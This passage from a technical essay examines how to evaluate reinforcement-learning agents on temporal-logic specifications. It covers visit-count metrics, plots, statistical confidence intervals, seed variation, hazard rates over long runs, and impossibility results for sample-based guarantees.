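The automaton determines what counts as an accepting visit, so the meaning of a visit count changes with the formula. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL's 4.16 rounds of blue and green required at least eight arrivals at a zone per episode, and its 1.71 rounds of three colours required at least five. The agent did about 2.4 times better on the first task when measured in rounds, but only about 1.6 times better when measured in arrivals. For GF blue alone, the simplest automaton makes an accepting visit at every step in blue, so a robot that stayed in a blue zone would score hundreds of visits.

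The count also depends on which of several equivalent automata is used for the formula. An automaton that makes an accepting visit only every tenth round yields a tenth of the usual score. *PlatoLTL* reports that for four of its 24 endless tasks, the translation tool Rabinizer built automata that make an accepting visit on their first move, whatever the robot does. On one of these tasks, which involves two drones, three baseline methods each score 1.0 from that visit alone, so they achieved nothing.

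This extra visit can distort comparisons considerably. On another of the four tasks, for a robot arm, an additional training signal raises the average from 1.2 visits to 7.4, an apparent sixfold improvement. Without the extra visit, the averages are 0.2 and 6.4, an improvement of about thirtyfold.

SpecRLBench's scores show how much the count can vary when the requirement stays the same, because its three response tasks in ZoneEnv are equivalent to its three recurrence tasks, like the blue and green pair compared earlier. Guo and colleagues report similar scores for the two sets, with 43.87 and 44.64 for DeepLTL and 55.84 and 54.91 for GenZ-LTL. On a simulated robot arm, the scores are 9.37 and 8.40 for DeepLTL and 13.05 and 12.03 for GenZ-LTL. Scores can therefore differ by about 10% between two ways of writing the same requirement, so a difference of that size doesn't show that one task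 is harder.

The papers use different counts for persistence tasks. Jackermeier and Abate count the steps the robot remains in the zone after committing to stay. In the GenZ-LTL evaluation, Guo and colleagues count backwards from the final step for as long as the robot is in the zone. Two hypothetical robots illustrate how much these counts can differ. Both run for 1,000 steps, from 0 to 999, and commit to staying when they first enter blue at step 100.

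| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent in blue | 100 to 899 | 100 to 119 and 600 to 999 |
| Steps it remains after committing | 800 | 20 |
| Steps counted back from the end | 0 | 400 |

A scores better on the first measure and B on the second. The second measure, which counts backwards, seems closer to the meaning of FG blue, which depends only on what happens in the long run, so B looks better. But B has already left blue once, and the recording doesn't show whether it will leave again.

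Some published visit counts are hard to interpret. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues report persistence scores in the thousands for ZoneEnv, but between 0.77 and 1.88 for the robot arm. Either the arm hardly ever stays in its target region, or the software counts something different for the arm. In the tests with several robots, response tasks score in the thousands for all three methods and persistence tasks score between 4.64 and 29.31, the reverse of the pattern for a single robot. This would make sense if the two row labels were accidentally swapped, but the numbers alone can't prove it.

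### Many visits without success, and success with few visits

Even with the formula, the automaton and the run length fixed, a higher count need not mean a better chance of satisfying the specification. For example, a robot that needs 224 steps per round completes 44 rounds in 10,000 steps. A faster robot that needs only 112 steps per round, but jams permanently on bare floor after 5,000 steps, also completes 44. Neither robot has entered a forbidden zone, so their scores are identical, yet the faster robot violates GF blue ∧ GF green and the slower one may well satisfy it. A list of visit times would reveal the difference, because the faster robot has no visits in the second half of the run. Adding the longest gap between visits to the usual tables would be useful for the same reason.

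Eventual discounting applies the discount factor γ only at accepting visits. A run that makes n accepting visits and then no more therefore earns a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the reward for a run that keeps making them forever. A robot that jams after 45 visits earns 99 per cent of the full reward if γ = 0.9, but about 9 per cent if γ = 0.998.

Jackermeier and Abate, extending a theorem by Voloshin and colleagues to many specifications at once, bound the effect on the trained agent. Let O be the expected number of accepting visits on runs that do *not* satisfy their specification, for the policy where this number is largest. The policy with the highest reward then has a satisfaction probability within

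2 log(1/γ) · O

of the best achievable one. If O is 30 and γ is 0.998, this is 0.12. The visits of failing runs are therefore the source of the error. A published visit count usually can't separate them from the visits of successful runs, because a finite recording doesn't reveal which runs will fail later.

A short plot can also make a policy that satisfies its task look like a failure. For example, *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin et al., 2022) presents a policy that mostly stands still yet satisfies its recurrence task with probability one.

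The room of six cells from the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the robot follows the same route, but at each step it makes its next move with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. It never enters yellow, and it completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 1. A round takes 400 steps on average, and the robot needs three moves to reach green for the first time. There is a nearly 99 per cent chance that it makes fewer than three moves in the first 50 steps, so almost every 50-step recording shows no completed round.

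LTL does not require speed, so a slow robot with a low visit count may satisfy the formula more reliably than a fast one. Few people would want such a slow robot, though, so speed is a legitimate requirement, and visit counts measure it well.

### What plots are good at

A plot can reveal problems with the labels, the agent or the specification that don't show up in a table of averages.

Labelling errors are the simplest example of a fault that can appear in a plot but not in the scores. Suppose the designers intended zones with a radius of 0.4, but the labelling function uses 0.5. The agent then gets credit for visits without entering the intended zones, and its scores are high. A plot would show the path turning round just outside the blue circle every time, provided the plotting code draws the circles with the intended radius and not the one in the labelling function.

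Plots can also show why an agent fails. On the layout that Jackermeier and Abate designed to test planning, GCRL-LTL succeeded in only 9.2 per cent of episodes. The plotted paths show that it picks the green zone as its target without accounting for the ban on blue, whereas DeepLTL goes to yellow. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues plot several methods on one finite task and use the paths to distinguish agents that break the safety constraint from those that stay safe but take long detours.

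The others rate is especially hard to interpret without plots. Guo and colleagues discuss the task ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), in which the robot may finish either where blue and green overlap or in magenta. If no blue and green zones overlap, magenta is the only option. An agent that searches for an overlap until time runs out and one that heads for magenta too slowly both count toward the others rate. The first agent needs a way to give up on an impossible subgoal, which GenZ-LTL provides through a time limit, while the second needs to navigate better.

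A plot can also show people that a formula doesn't mean what they intended. In the task ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta, the ban on blue ends as soon as the robot reaches green or yellow, so a successful run may then drive through blue on its way to magenta. Anyone who meant "never enter blue" is likely to notice this in a plot, but not in the success rate, where the run counts as a success.

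One of the persistence tasks that Jackermeier and Abate tested is harder to read:

G((green ∨ yellow) → F blue) ∧ FG(green ∨ magenta).

The robot can satisfy the formula only by settling in magenta, although the second half appears to allow green too. The first half requires a later visit to blue after every step in green, and ZoneEnv's zones normally don't overlap, so a robot that stays in green for ever violates the formula. DeepLTL's published score for this task, an average of 570.37 steps in the target region, doesn't show which colour the robot settled in, but a plot of the same runs would.

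## How much do many runs of limited length tell us?

A violation rate, unlike a visit count, estimates a well-defined probability. "No yellow in the first 1,000 steps" is a bounded property, so every 1,000-step run either satisfies or violates it. Let p be the probability that such a run enters yellow. Statistical model checking estimates probabilities like p from random runs.

Suppose 20 of 500 independent runs enter yellow. The observed rate is 4 per cent, but the true probability p may be higher or lower. A sound method for 95 per cent confidence intervals produces an interval containing p in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments, whatever p is.

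Hoeffding's inequality gives one such method. It limits how far the observed rate p̂ is likely to be from p after n runs:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.061 for 500 runs, so the interval runs from 0 to about 10 per cent. The formula is easy to use for planning and also works for averages of any score with known limits, such as visits per 1,000 steps.

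The Clopper–Pearson interval applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, but it uses their exact binomial distribution. For 20 violations in 500 runs, its lower end is the p at which 20 or more violations would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its upper end is the p at which 20 or fewer would. The resulting interval is 2.5 to 6.1 per cent, less than half the width of Hoeffding's.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for estimating probabilities. It needs at most 9,701 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, whereas Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445. They advise against the textbook Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), because for many values of p it contains the true value less often than it should. If no run enters yellow,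 for example, the Wald interval has zero width and implies that p is zero. In their survey of existing tools' default settings, five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, but only two of the ten that work towards a chosen precision did.

### When no run fails

Testers of a well-trained agent often see no violations at all. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the p at which this falls to 0.05:

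p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 3 per cent for 100 clean runs and about 0.6 per cent for 500. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes almost 3,000 clean runs. Hoeffding's one-sided bound for 500 clean runs is 5.5 per cent, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice here.

The bound assumes that the tester fixed both the agent and the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with a true violation rate of 3 per cent, and tests each one for 100 episodes. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one network completes its test without a violation. If the team publishes only that network's result, the bound of 2.95 per cent is below the true rate. The team can avoid this by choosing a network and then testing it on new episodes.

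Adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough causes a similar problem. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they find the mistake in most earlier work on their problem. They use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of intervals that are all correct with the stated confidence, so a tester may stop at any time. A simpler option is to calculate the number of runs beforehand and keep to it.

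### Episodes are not seeds

If one trained network completes 500 episodes without violating the specification, that is evidence about that network, but whether the training method reliably produces such networks is a separate question. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares a single agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm that produces agents to a subspecies. Running the same rat through a maze 500 times shows little about how much rats differ.

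Suppose one training run in ten produces a network that always drives into yellow, and the rest produce networks that never do. The method's average violation rate is then 10 per cent, but five training runs with different random seeds have a 59 per cent chance of all producing good networks. If they do, testing each network for 100 episodes gives 500 episodes without a violation. Treating these episodes as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the violation rate, at 95 per cent confidence. If we count networks instead of episodes, the same results show only, at the same confidence level, that no more than 45 per cent of training runs produce bad networks.

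Published spreads between seeds can show whether the trained networks differ in violation rate. Guo and colleagues report DeepLTL's violation rate on the ZoneEnv recurrence tasks as 0.34 ± 0.13. If 0.13 is the standard deviation between seeds, the networks probably differ, because with 100 runs per seed, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.05. A t-interval from the five seeds is about 18 to 50 per cent, whereas treating all 500 runs as independent gives 30 to 38 per cent. GenZ-LTL's rate is 0.04 ± 0.02, and chance alone would produce a spread of 0.02 if its five networks were equally safe.

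The variance of an average over S networks with E episodes each is approximately

σ²(networks)/S + σ²(episodes)/(S × E).

Running more episodes per network reduces the noise in measuring each network's success rate, but not the variation between networks trained from different seeds. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the sources of variation in 60 training runs on a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a red ball. Detecting a 5-point difference in success between two kinds of network would take 43 seeds, and evaluating each network three times instead of once would reduce that only to 36. A 10-point difference would take 11 seeds, and a 20-point difference would take three.

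Results also vary with the choice of test maps. In the same study, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for 64 fixed maps but 178 for maps in general, and adding maps is a much more efficient way to reach that precision than adding seeds. ZoneEnv mostly avoids this problem by using fresh layouts.

A table of results should therefore list the violations for each network separately. Counts of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 per 100 episodes and counts of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 19 both average 4 per cent, but in the second set one training run went badly wrong. Each network can have its own Clopper–Pearson interval, but a claim about the method needs an interval based on the variation between networks, and five seeds are a weak basis for one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that using few seeds can also make this variation look smaller than it is.

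Even episodes from a single network may not be independent. For one of the robot-arm policies in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), results varied three times as much between blocks of test episodes as they would have if the episodes were independent. In a simulator with no randomness after the start, a deterministic policy repeats the same run from the same layout and starting state, so 500 repetitions give no more information than one.

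### From one episode to long operation

A deployed robot may have to work for much longer than a test episode. Suppose its risk of entering yellow is q in every episode length, whatever has happened before. The probability of staying out of yellow for n lengths is then (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 4 per cent, the rate Guo and colleagues found for GenZ-LTL, the chance of a violation is about 34 per cent within ten lengths and 98 per cent within a hundred. Over an infinite run, the probability of satisfying G ¬yellow is zero, as it was for the robot that strays on 1 per cent of its round trips.

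The same calculation shows how quickly a good test result becomes less informative as the runs in question get longer. Five hundred clean episodes support an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the chance of a violation per episode length. At that rate, the chance of a violation within a hundred lengths is 45 per cent. Five clean runs of a hundred lengths each give the same bound, because under constant risk only the total time observed matters.

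A constant risk is plausible for a robot that has settled into a routine. For a finite Markov chain that stops when it reaches a failure state, a quasi-stationary distribution is a distribution over states that stays the same as long as no failure occurs. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) gives the standard result that the risk per step is exactly constant if the chain starts from this distribution. Test episodes start elsewhere, so the risk during the first lap may differ from the risk later. The result also applies to a single chain, whereas a test usually covers many rooms.

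### When the risk falls or rises

The table compares four hypothetical robots that all violate the ban on yellow in 4 per cent of single-length episodes.

| How the risk behaves | Violation within 10 lengths | Within 50 | Within 100 | Never enters yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in every length, in every room | 34% | 87% | 98% | 0% |
| 8% in every length in half the rooms, none in the others | 28% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
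| 4% of starts fail at once, the others never | 4% | 4% | 4% | 96% |
| 4% in the first length, then 4 points more in each further length | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No number of equal-length episodes, each in a new room, can distinguish these robots, even though their probabilities of satisfying G ¬yellow range from 0 to 96 per cent.

In the second row, the risk in each room is constant, but the pooled risk falls because the robots in dangerous rooms fail first, so a growing share of the remaining runs come from safe rooms. Researchers who study how AI agents cope with longer tasks have argued about the same effect. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk per minute of human working time. Ord later withdrew this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in favour of Weibull curves, in which the probability of surviving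 to time t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The risk falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Fits to data from AI agents gave values of k around 0.6.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that such a fit is also compatible with a constant or even rising risk within each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the explanations. For the robot in the second row, two independent runs of ten lengths in the same room are both clean 59 per cent of the time. If all rooms were alike and gave the same overall rate, the figure would be 51 per cent.

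The risk can rise for physical reasons, such as a draining battery, or because of what the agent has learned. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, which had a time limit of 32 steps, a simple linear model could predict the current step fairly accurately from the memory of the trained recurrent networks. An agent whose memory encodes the current step may behave unpredictably once it runs past its training length, where short tests provide no data.

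In experiments with two language models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Short tests can therefore overstate accuracy on even the early part of a long task.

Longer test runs address these problems. Twenty runs of 50 lengths would leave about three clean runs for the first robot in the table, ten for the second, 19 for the third and none for the fourth. Testers should record when each violation occurs. For each length, they should then take the runs that are still clean at its start and calculate the share that enter yellow during it. A roughly constant share supports extrapolation within the tested range, but a rising share is a reason for caution.

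The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a confidence band for the entire distribution of a random quantity. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound quantiles as well as averages. If a tester records the time of the first violation in each of 500 runs, the band extends 6.1 percentage points either side of the observed curve at every time up to the end of the test. The tester can therefore choose any deadline in that range after seeing the data, and the interval will still be valid.

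### One long run or many short ones

Suppose a tester can run 100,000 steps in total and the robot needs 200 steps per lap. The table gives the chance that a fault occurs at least once under three ways of dividing the steps.

| Fault | 100 runs of 5 laps | 10 runs of 50 laps | 1 run of 500 laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift: the path misses blue from lap 32 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare start: from 2% of starts the robot drives straight into yellow | 87% | 18% | 2% |
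| Constant trap: 0.1% chance of jamming on each lap | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Late trap: 1% chance of jamming on each lap, from lap 51 | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Short runs cannot reveal the drift or the late trap, however many there are. One long run is almost useless for finding rare bad starts, because it has only one start. For the constant trap, only the total number of laps matters, but a jam is much easier to notice in a long run. A robot that jams on the last lap of a five-lap run may just look slow, while one that jams in a 500-lap run will probably stand still for thousands of steps, although the rest of that run then reveals little else.

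A mixed design seems best for most agents, with hundreds of short runs from fresh starts and perhaps ten or twenty much longer ones. The long runs should also have different starts, because otherwise they could all miss the same bad region.

### Runs that end undecided

For a property with a deadline, Budde and colleagues generate runs long enough to reach it. Undecided runs occur when a property has no deadline or a recording ends early.

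Take ¬yellow U blue again. Of 100 runs, 70 reach blue first, 10 enter yellow first and 20 have reached neither colour when time runs out. There are three simple ways to calculate a success rate:

- counting the undecided runs as failures gives 70 per cent;
- counting them as successes gives 90 per cent;
- dropping them gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent.

If the requirement is to reach blue within the time allowed, the first figure is correct, because a robot that runs out of time has failed. For the original formula, which has no deadline, the 20 undecided runs could have ended in success or failure. A cautious interval therefore calculates its lower end from 70 successes and its upper end from 90, which gives 60 to 95 per cent by the Clopper–Pearson method. Dropping the undecided runs is justified only if they would eventually have turned out like the others, which is doubtful because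 they probably come from rooms where blue is hard to reach. For a prohibition, the convention is reversed, so a complete run without yellow counts as a success for "no yellow in the first 1,000 steps".

Recordings that end early need different treatment. Suppose 100 runs should last 1,000 steps. Four robots enter yellow in the first 500 steps, a power cut then ends 46 clean recordings, and five of the remaining 50 robots enter yellow in the second half. Counting the interrupted runs as clean gives a violation rate of 9 per cent, and dropping them gives 9 out of 54, or about 17 per cent. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical studies, uses each run for as long as it was observed. It estimates the chance of staying clean as 0.96 for the first half and 0.90 for the second, so the violation rate is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6 per cent. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM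 Agents* (2026) uses the same method for language-model agents that have not ended an episode by its twentieth and last step.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that interrupted runs would have faced the same risk as those that continued. Random power cuts fit this assumption, but collisions may not. A robot that ends its ZoneEnv episodes by hitting walls is probably also more likely to enter a yellow zone. Treating collisions like random power cuts would then make the robot look safer than it is, so testers should report collisions as a separate outcome.

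## Can more data ever settle an unbounded claim?

To say anything about the time after a test ends, the tester has to assume something about how the risk develops. Collecting more data can remove the need for that assumption if the claim has a deadline, but not if the claim is that something "never" happens or happens "again and again", even with one fixed policy and one forbidden zone.

### Two rooms that look alike

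Suppose a robot follows a fixed policy in one of two rooms. In the first room it can never enter yellow. The second room is the same, except that the robot slips into yellow with probability p at each step. The chance of no slip in N steps there is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 37 per cent for p = 1/10,000 and N = 10,000. A recording of 10,000 steps without yellow would therefore be unsurprising in either room, yet G ¬yellow has satisfaction probability 1 in the first room and 0 in the second.

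A longer recording would almost certainly show this slip, but it could still miss a rarer one. The table gives the chance of missing this slip altogether.

| Steps recorded | p = 1/10,000 | p = 1/100,000 | p = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

For every p above zero, some N is large enough to reveal the slip. No single N is large enough for every p.

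Confidence intervals can't get round this. Suppose a method computes 95 per cent intervals for the satisfaction probability of G ¬yellow, and that they are valid in every room. The true value in the second room is 0, so the interval may exclude 0 there at most 5 per cent of the time. Clean recordings look the same in both rooms, and they make up a share (1 − p)ᴺ of the recordings in the second. If x is the chance that the interval excludes 0 in the first room, then

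x(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05.

This has to hold for every positive p, however small, so x is at most 0.05. Even in the perfectly safe room, the interval reaches down to 0 at least 95 per cent of the time, however large N is.

The upper end of the interval can move, because a violation during the test also violates the unbounded formula. With 20 violations in 500 runs, as in the earlier example, the satisfaction probability is at most 97.5 per cent and could be anything below that. For F blue, only the lower end can move. If 480 of 500 runs reach blue, the satisfaction probability is at least 93.9 per cent and could be 100. For GF blue, neither end moves, because the formula has no good or bad prefixes.

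Ten thousand clean steps count in favour of the safe room, but how much depends on prior beliefs about p, and the data can't show which prior is right. Suppose someone initially gives even odds that p is exactly zero. If they otherwise consider all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the clean steps raise their probability for zero to 99.99 per cent. If they instead spread the other half of their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 1, it rises only to 61 per cent.

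### The same problem in training

Littman and colleagues used a version of the two-room argument to show why an agent in training has difficulty choosing between policies for an LTL specification. In their example, each of two actions keeps the agent in a good state with some unknown probability. If only one of those probabilities is exactly 1, only that action is near-optimal for "stay in the good state for ever", and no fixed number of trials can distinguish 1 from slightly less than 1. Small model errors matter less with discounted rewards, because a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment.

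Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Under their definition, a PAC learner must, for any ε and δ, have a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment. X green is therefore PAC-learnable, but F blue, G ¬yellow, GF blue and the patrol specification are not.

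The proof uses two environments, each with states g, h and q and actions a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in g, and its task is F h. In the first environment, a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. In the second, the two actions are swapped. In both, the agent stays in g with probability 1 − p, and it can never leave h or q.

Every run ends in h or q with probability 1. Since the second environment swaps the actions, a policy's chance of reaching h there equals its chance of reaching q in the first, so its two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1. The best achievable value is 1 in each environment, so no policy is within ε of optimal in both for any ε below 1/2.

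Until the learner has seen an exit from g, its data look the same in both environments. Whatever policy it picks, its chance of being right is at most 1/2 in at least one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that environment the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ,

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 2,300 samples when p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p is 0.000001. The environments have three states and two actions in both cases, so no limit on N that depends only on the numbers of states and actions can be correct for every p. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

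### Why one pair of environments covers so many formulas

Yang and colleagues introduce uncommittable words to generalize from F h to other formulas. An uncommittable word is an endless sequence of labels, made up of a finite start and a repeating part, that could always have turned out differently. Switching to the same continuation after any number of repetitions would make a sequence that satisfies the formula violate it, or the reverse.

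| Formula | Repeated part | Detour | Change in truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬yellow | bare floor | yellow once, then bare floor for ever | true to false |
| F blue | bare floor | blue once, then bare floor for ever | false to true |
| GF blue | blue | bare floor for ever | true to false |
| GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow | blue, green | yellow once, then blue and green for ever | true to false |

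They prove that every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable word that satisfies it, and every formula outside the safety class has one that violates it. A formula that cannot be decided within any fixed number of steps is outside at least one of these classes, so it has an uncommittable word.

The last step is to build the word into the environments. Suppose the patrol robot alternates between blue and green and chooses one of two corridors on each lap. One corridor has a small chance p of leading to a wing where the robot will patrol safely forever. The other has the same chance of leading through yellow. Satisfying the specification then means reaching the safe wing, which is the task F h again, so the same bound applies.

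Alur and colleagues showed that at least one safety specification is not PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues concurrently proved a theorem that is stronger because it covers each formula separately, so no unbounded specification is an exception.

### How real algorithms responded

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, which combined five ways of turning LTL formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. In one experiment they used the task F h and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps. They gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples and measured how often training produced a policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

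For each p, the share of successful training runs rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed for 90 per cent success grew exponentially. Since they lowered p by a constant factor each time, growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential from one step to the next. The theoretical minimum grows in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The other algorithms gave similar results, as did a second task on a grid with trap cells.

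The algorithms may still work well in practice, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

### From learning a policy to evaluating one

Finding a good policy can be much easier than showing that a given policy is good. For example, if a robot has only one possible action, its only policy is optimal. But whether that policy keeps the robot out of yellow for ever may still depend on a slip that nobody has seen.

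The impossibility result also applies to evaluation. In the pair of environments above, the policy "always choose a₁" satisfies the formula with probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A tester who could evaluate this policy from a limited number of samples could therefore identify the environment and pick the right action. Since such a pair exists for every formula that no fixed number of steps decides, evaluation from a limited number of samples is impossible for these formulas too. The result is not evidence against any particular agent. DeepLTL may have an excellent policy for most layouts in ZoneEnv, but test runs alone can't guarantee it.

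Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether samples can establish that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability one. As proof they require a certificate, here a function that assigns each state a non-negative number. This number must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the run reaches the target. In their counterexample, one state leads to the target with a tiny probability and otherwise back to itself. Until the transition to the target occurs, the state looks like a dead end, and a policy that can get stuck in a dead end has no certificate.

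If half the runs pass through this state and its exit has probability 0.001, producing a correct certificate with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 2,300 samples. That number grows without limit as the exit becomes rarer. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no sample size based only on the size of the environment and the desired confidence is enough, either to find a certificate or to check one proposed by someone else. In this example the unseen transition would make the policy better than it looks, unlike a slip into yellow, which makes it worse.

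### If the smallest probability is known

These arguments all rely on transitions with arbitrarily small probabilities. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) showed in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that one can estimate the satisfaction probability of any LTL formula for a finite Markov chain if every possible transition is known to have probability at least m.

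They watch each run until it appears to have settled into a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that it will keep revisiting and never leave. If the set did have an exit, the exit would start from one of its states and have at least probability m on each visit. Once the run has visited every state in the set k times, the chance of having missed such an exit is at most

(1 − m)ᵏ.

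For m = 0.01 and k = 500, this is about 0.7 per cent.

In the room of six cells, the robot visits each state of its loop once per lap, so 500 laps are enough if m is 0.01. In the version where the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping into yellow each time it crosses the top middle cell, it completes 500 laps without slipping 37 per cent of the time. A tester who wrongly assumed m = 0.01 would then declare the loop permanent, believing that the risk of error was below 1 per cent. With the correct m, reaching the same confidence takes about 5,000 laps.

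A run may linger in several sets of states before it reaches a real component, and each set could be mistaken for one. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits for each new candidate, and they count only visits made after the set became a candidate. With m = 0.01 and a total error of 1 per cent, the first candidate needs 528 visits to every state, and each later candidate needs 69 more than the one before.

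To check an LTL formula, the method runs a deterministic automaton alongside the chain. This doesn't change m, because the labels determine the automaton's moves. When a set passes the test, the method checks whether it satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. A finite run checked against GF blue, for which LTL3 can only return "unknown", then gets a yes or a no with a known bound on the probability of error. Many such runs give an estimate of the satisfaction probability.

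The time this takes depends more on the chain's shape than on its size. In reachability tests, a chain of 4,022 states with components of five states took 7.8 seconds, and one of 6,002 states with components of up to 500 states took 431 seconds. A chain of only 39 states timed out because its runs passed through many false candidates.

Certificates can also be learned when m is known. Akshay and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from samples, compute the expected time to reach the target in the estimated model, and prove that this function is a valid certificate for the real environment if the estimates are accurate enough. In their tests on finite environments, the function was often valid even when the estimates were less accurate than the proof requires.

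### If the time to settle is known

Other guarantees assume a known time by which a run's finite behaviour reflects its infinite behaviour. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses a mixing time T. The probability of reaching a set of states where the agent can satisfy the formula for ever within T steps must be within ε of the probability of ever reaching such a set. Given T, the paper's algorithm learns a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the environment and the automaton.

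The test used an environment with eight states, two actions and a recurrence task, with T = 15 and 95 per cent confidence. The algorithm stopped after 55,321 steps for an error of 0.05 and after 274,968 steps for an error of 0.01. In the second case, it already had the optimal policy at step 204,468 and used the remaining 70,500 steps to confirm it.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a recurrence time instead. This is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some bottom component twice. They describe a simple way to evaluate a fixed policy with it. The tester records many runs of length T, graphs the transitions in each, finds the component where the run ended, and counts the runs whose component satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs are enough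 to estimate the satisfaction probability to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Half of that margin allows for runs that had not settled by step T, and the other half allows for sampling error.

A known minimum probability m gives an upper limit on the recurrence time. For a chain with n states, Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2n log(ε/2) / log(1 − mⁿ).

This limit is correct but often useless. In one example, an agent on a small grid has to keep returning to two cells and avoid a trap. The product with the automaton has 12 states, and the recurrence time is 19 steps for ε = 0.05, but with m = 0.2 the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion.

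Knowing the recurrence time seems to require already knowing the answer. If the robot slips into yellow with probability 1/10,000 per step, its run settles only after the slip, so T is at least 30,000 for ε = 0.05. Someone who knows that T is 200 has therefore ruled out this slip before recording any runs. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and increasing it step by step, but the learner then cannot tell when T is large enough.

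### Intervals without a promised width

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, drop the guarantee of a particular precision. Their algorithm estimates the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. The user can stop it at any time and get an interval that is correct with the chosen confidence, though the interval may be as wide as 0 to 1. The method still needs a known minimum transition probability, because otherwise it could never rule out an unobserved transition leading out of a set of states.

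The intervals come from cautious estimates of each transition's probability. In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. After five tries, one has reached the goal and four have reached the dead end. At 90 per cent confidence per transition, the margin of error for five tries is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. The upper end of the interval for reaching the goal therefore drops to 0.68, and the lower end stays at 0. After 500 tries, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

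Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 standard models. The interval was narrower than 0.1 for six models, but for five it was still the full range from 0 to 1. When they also gave the algorithm the number of different successors each action has in each state, the interval was narrower than 0.1 for all 16. With this number, the algorithm can rule out a missing exit once every successor has occurred. Much of the uncertainty had come from transitions that might exist but had not occurred.

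### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

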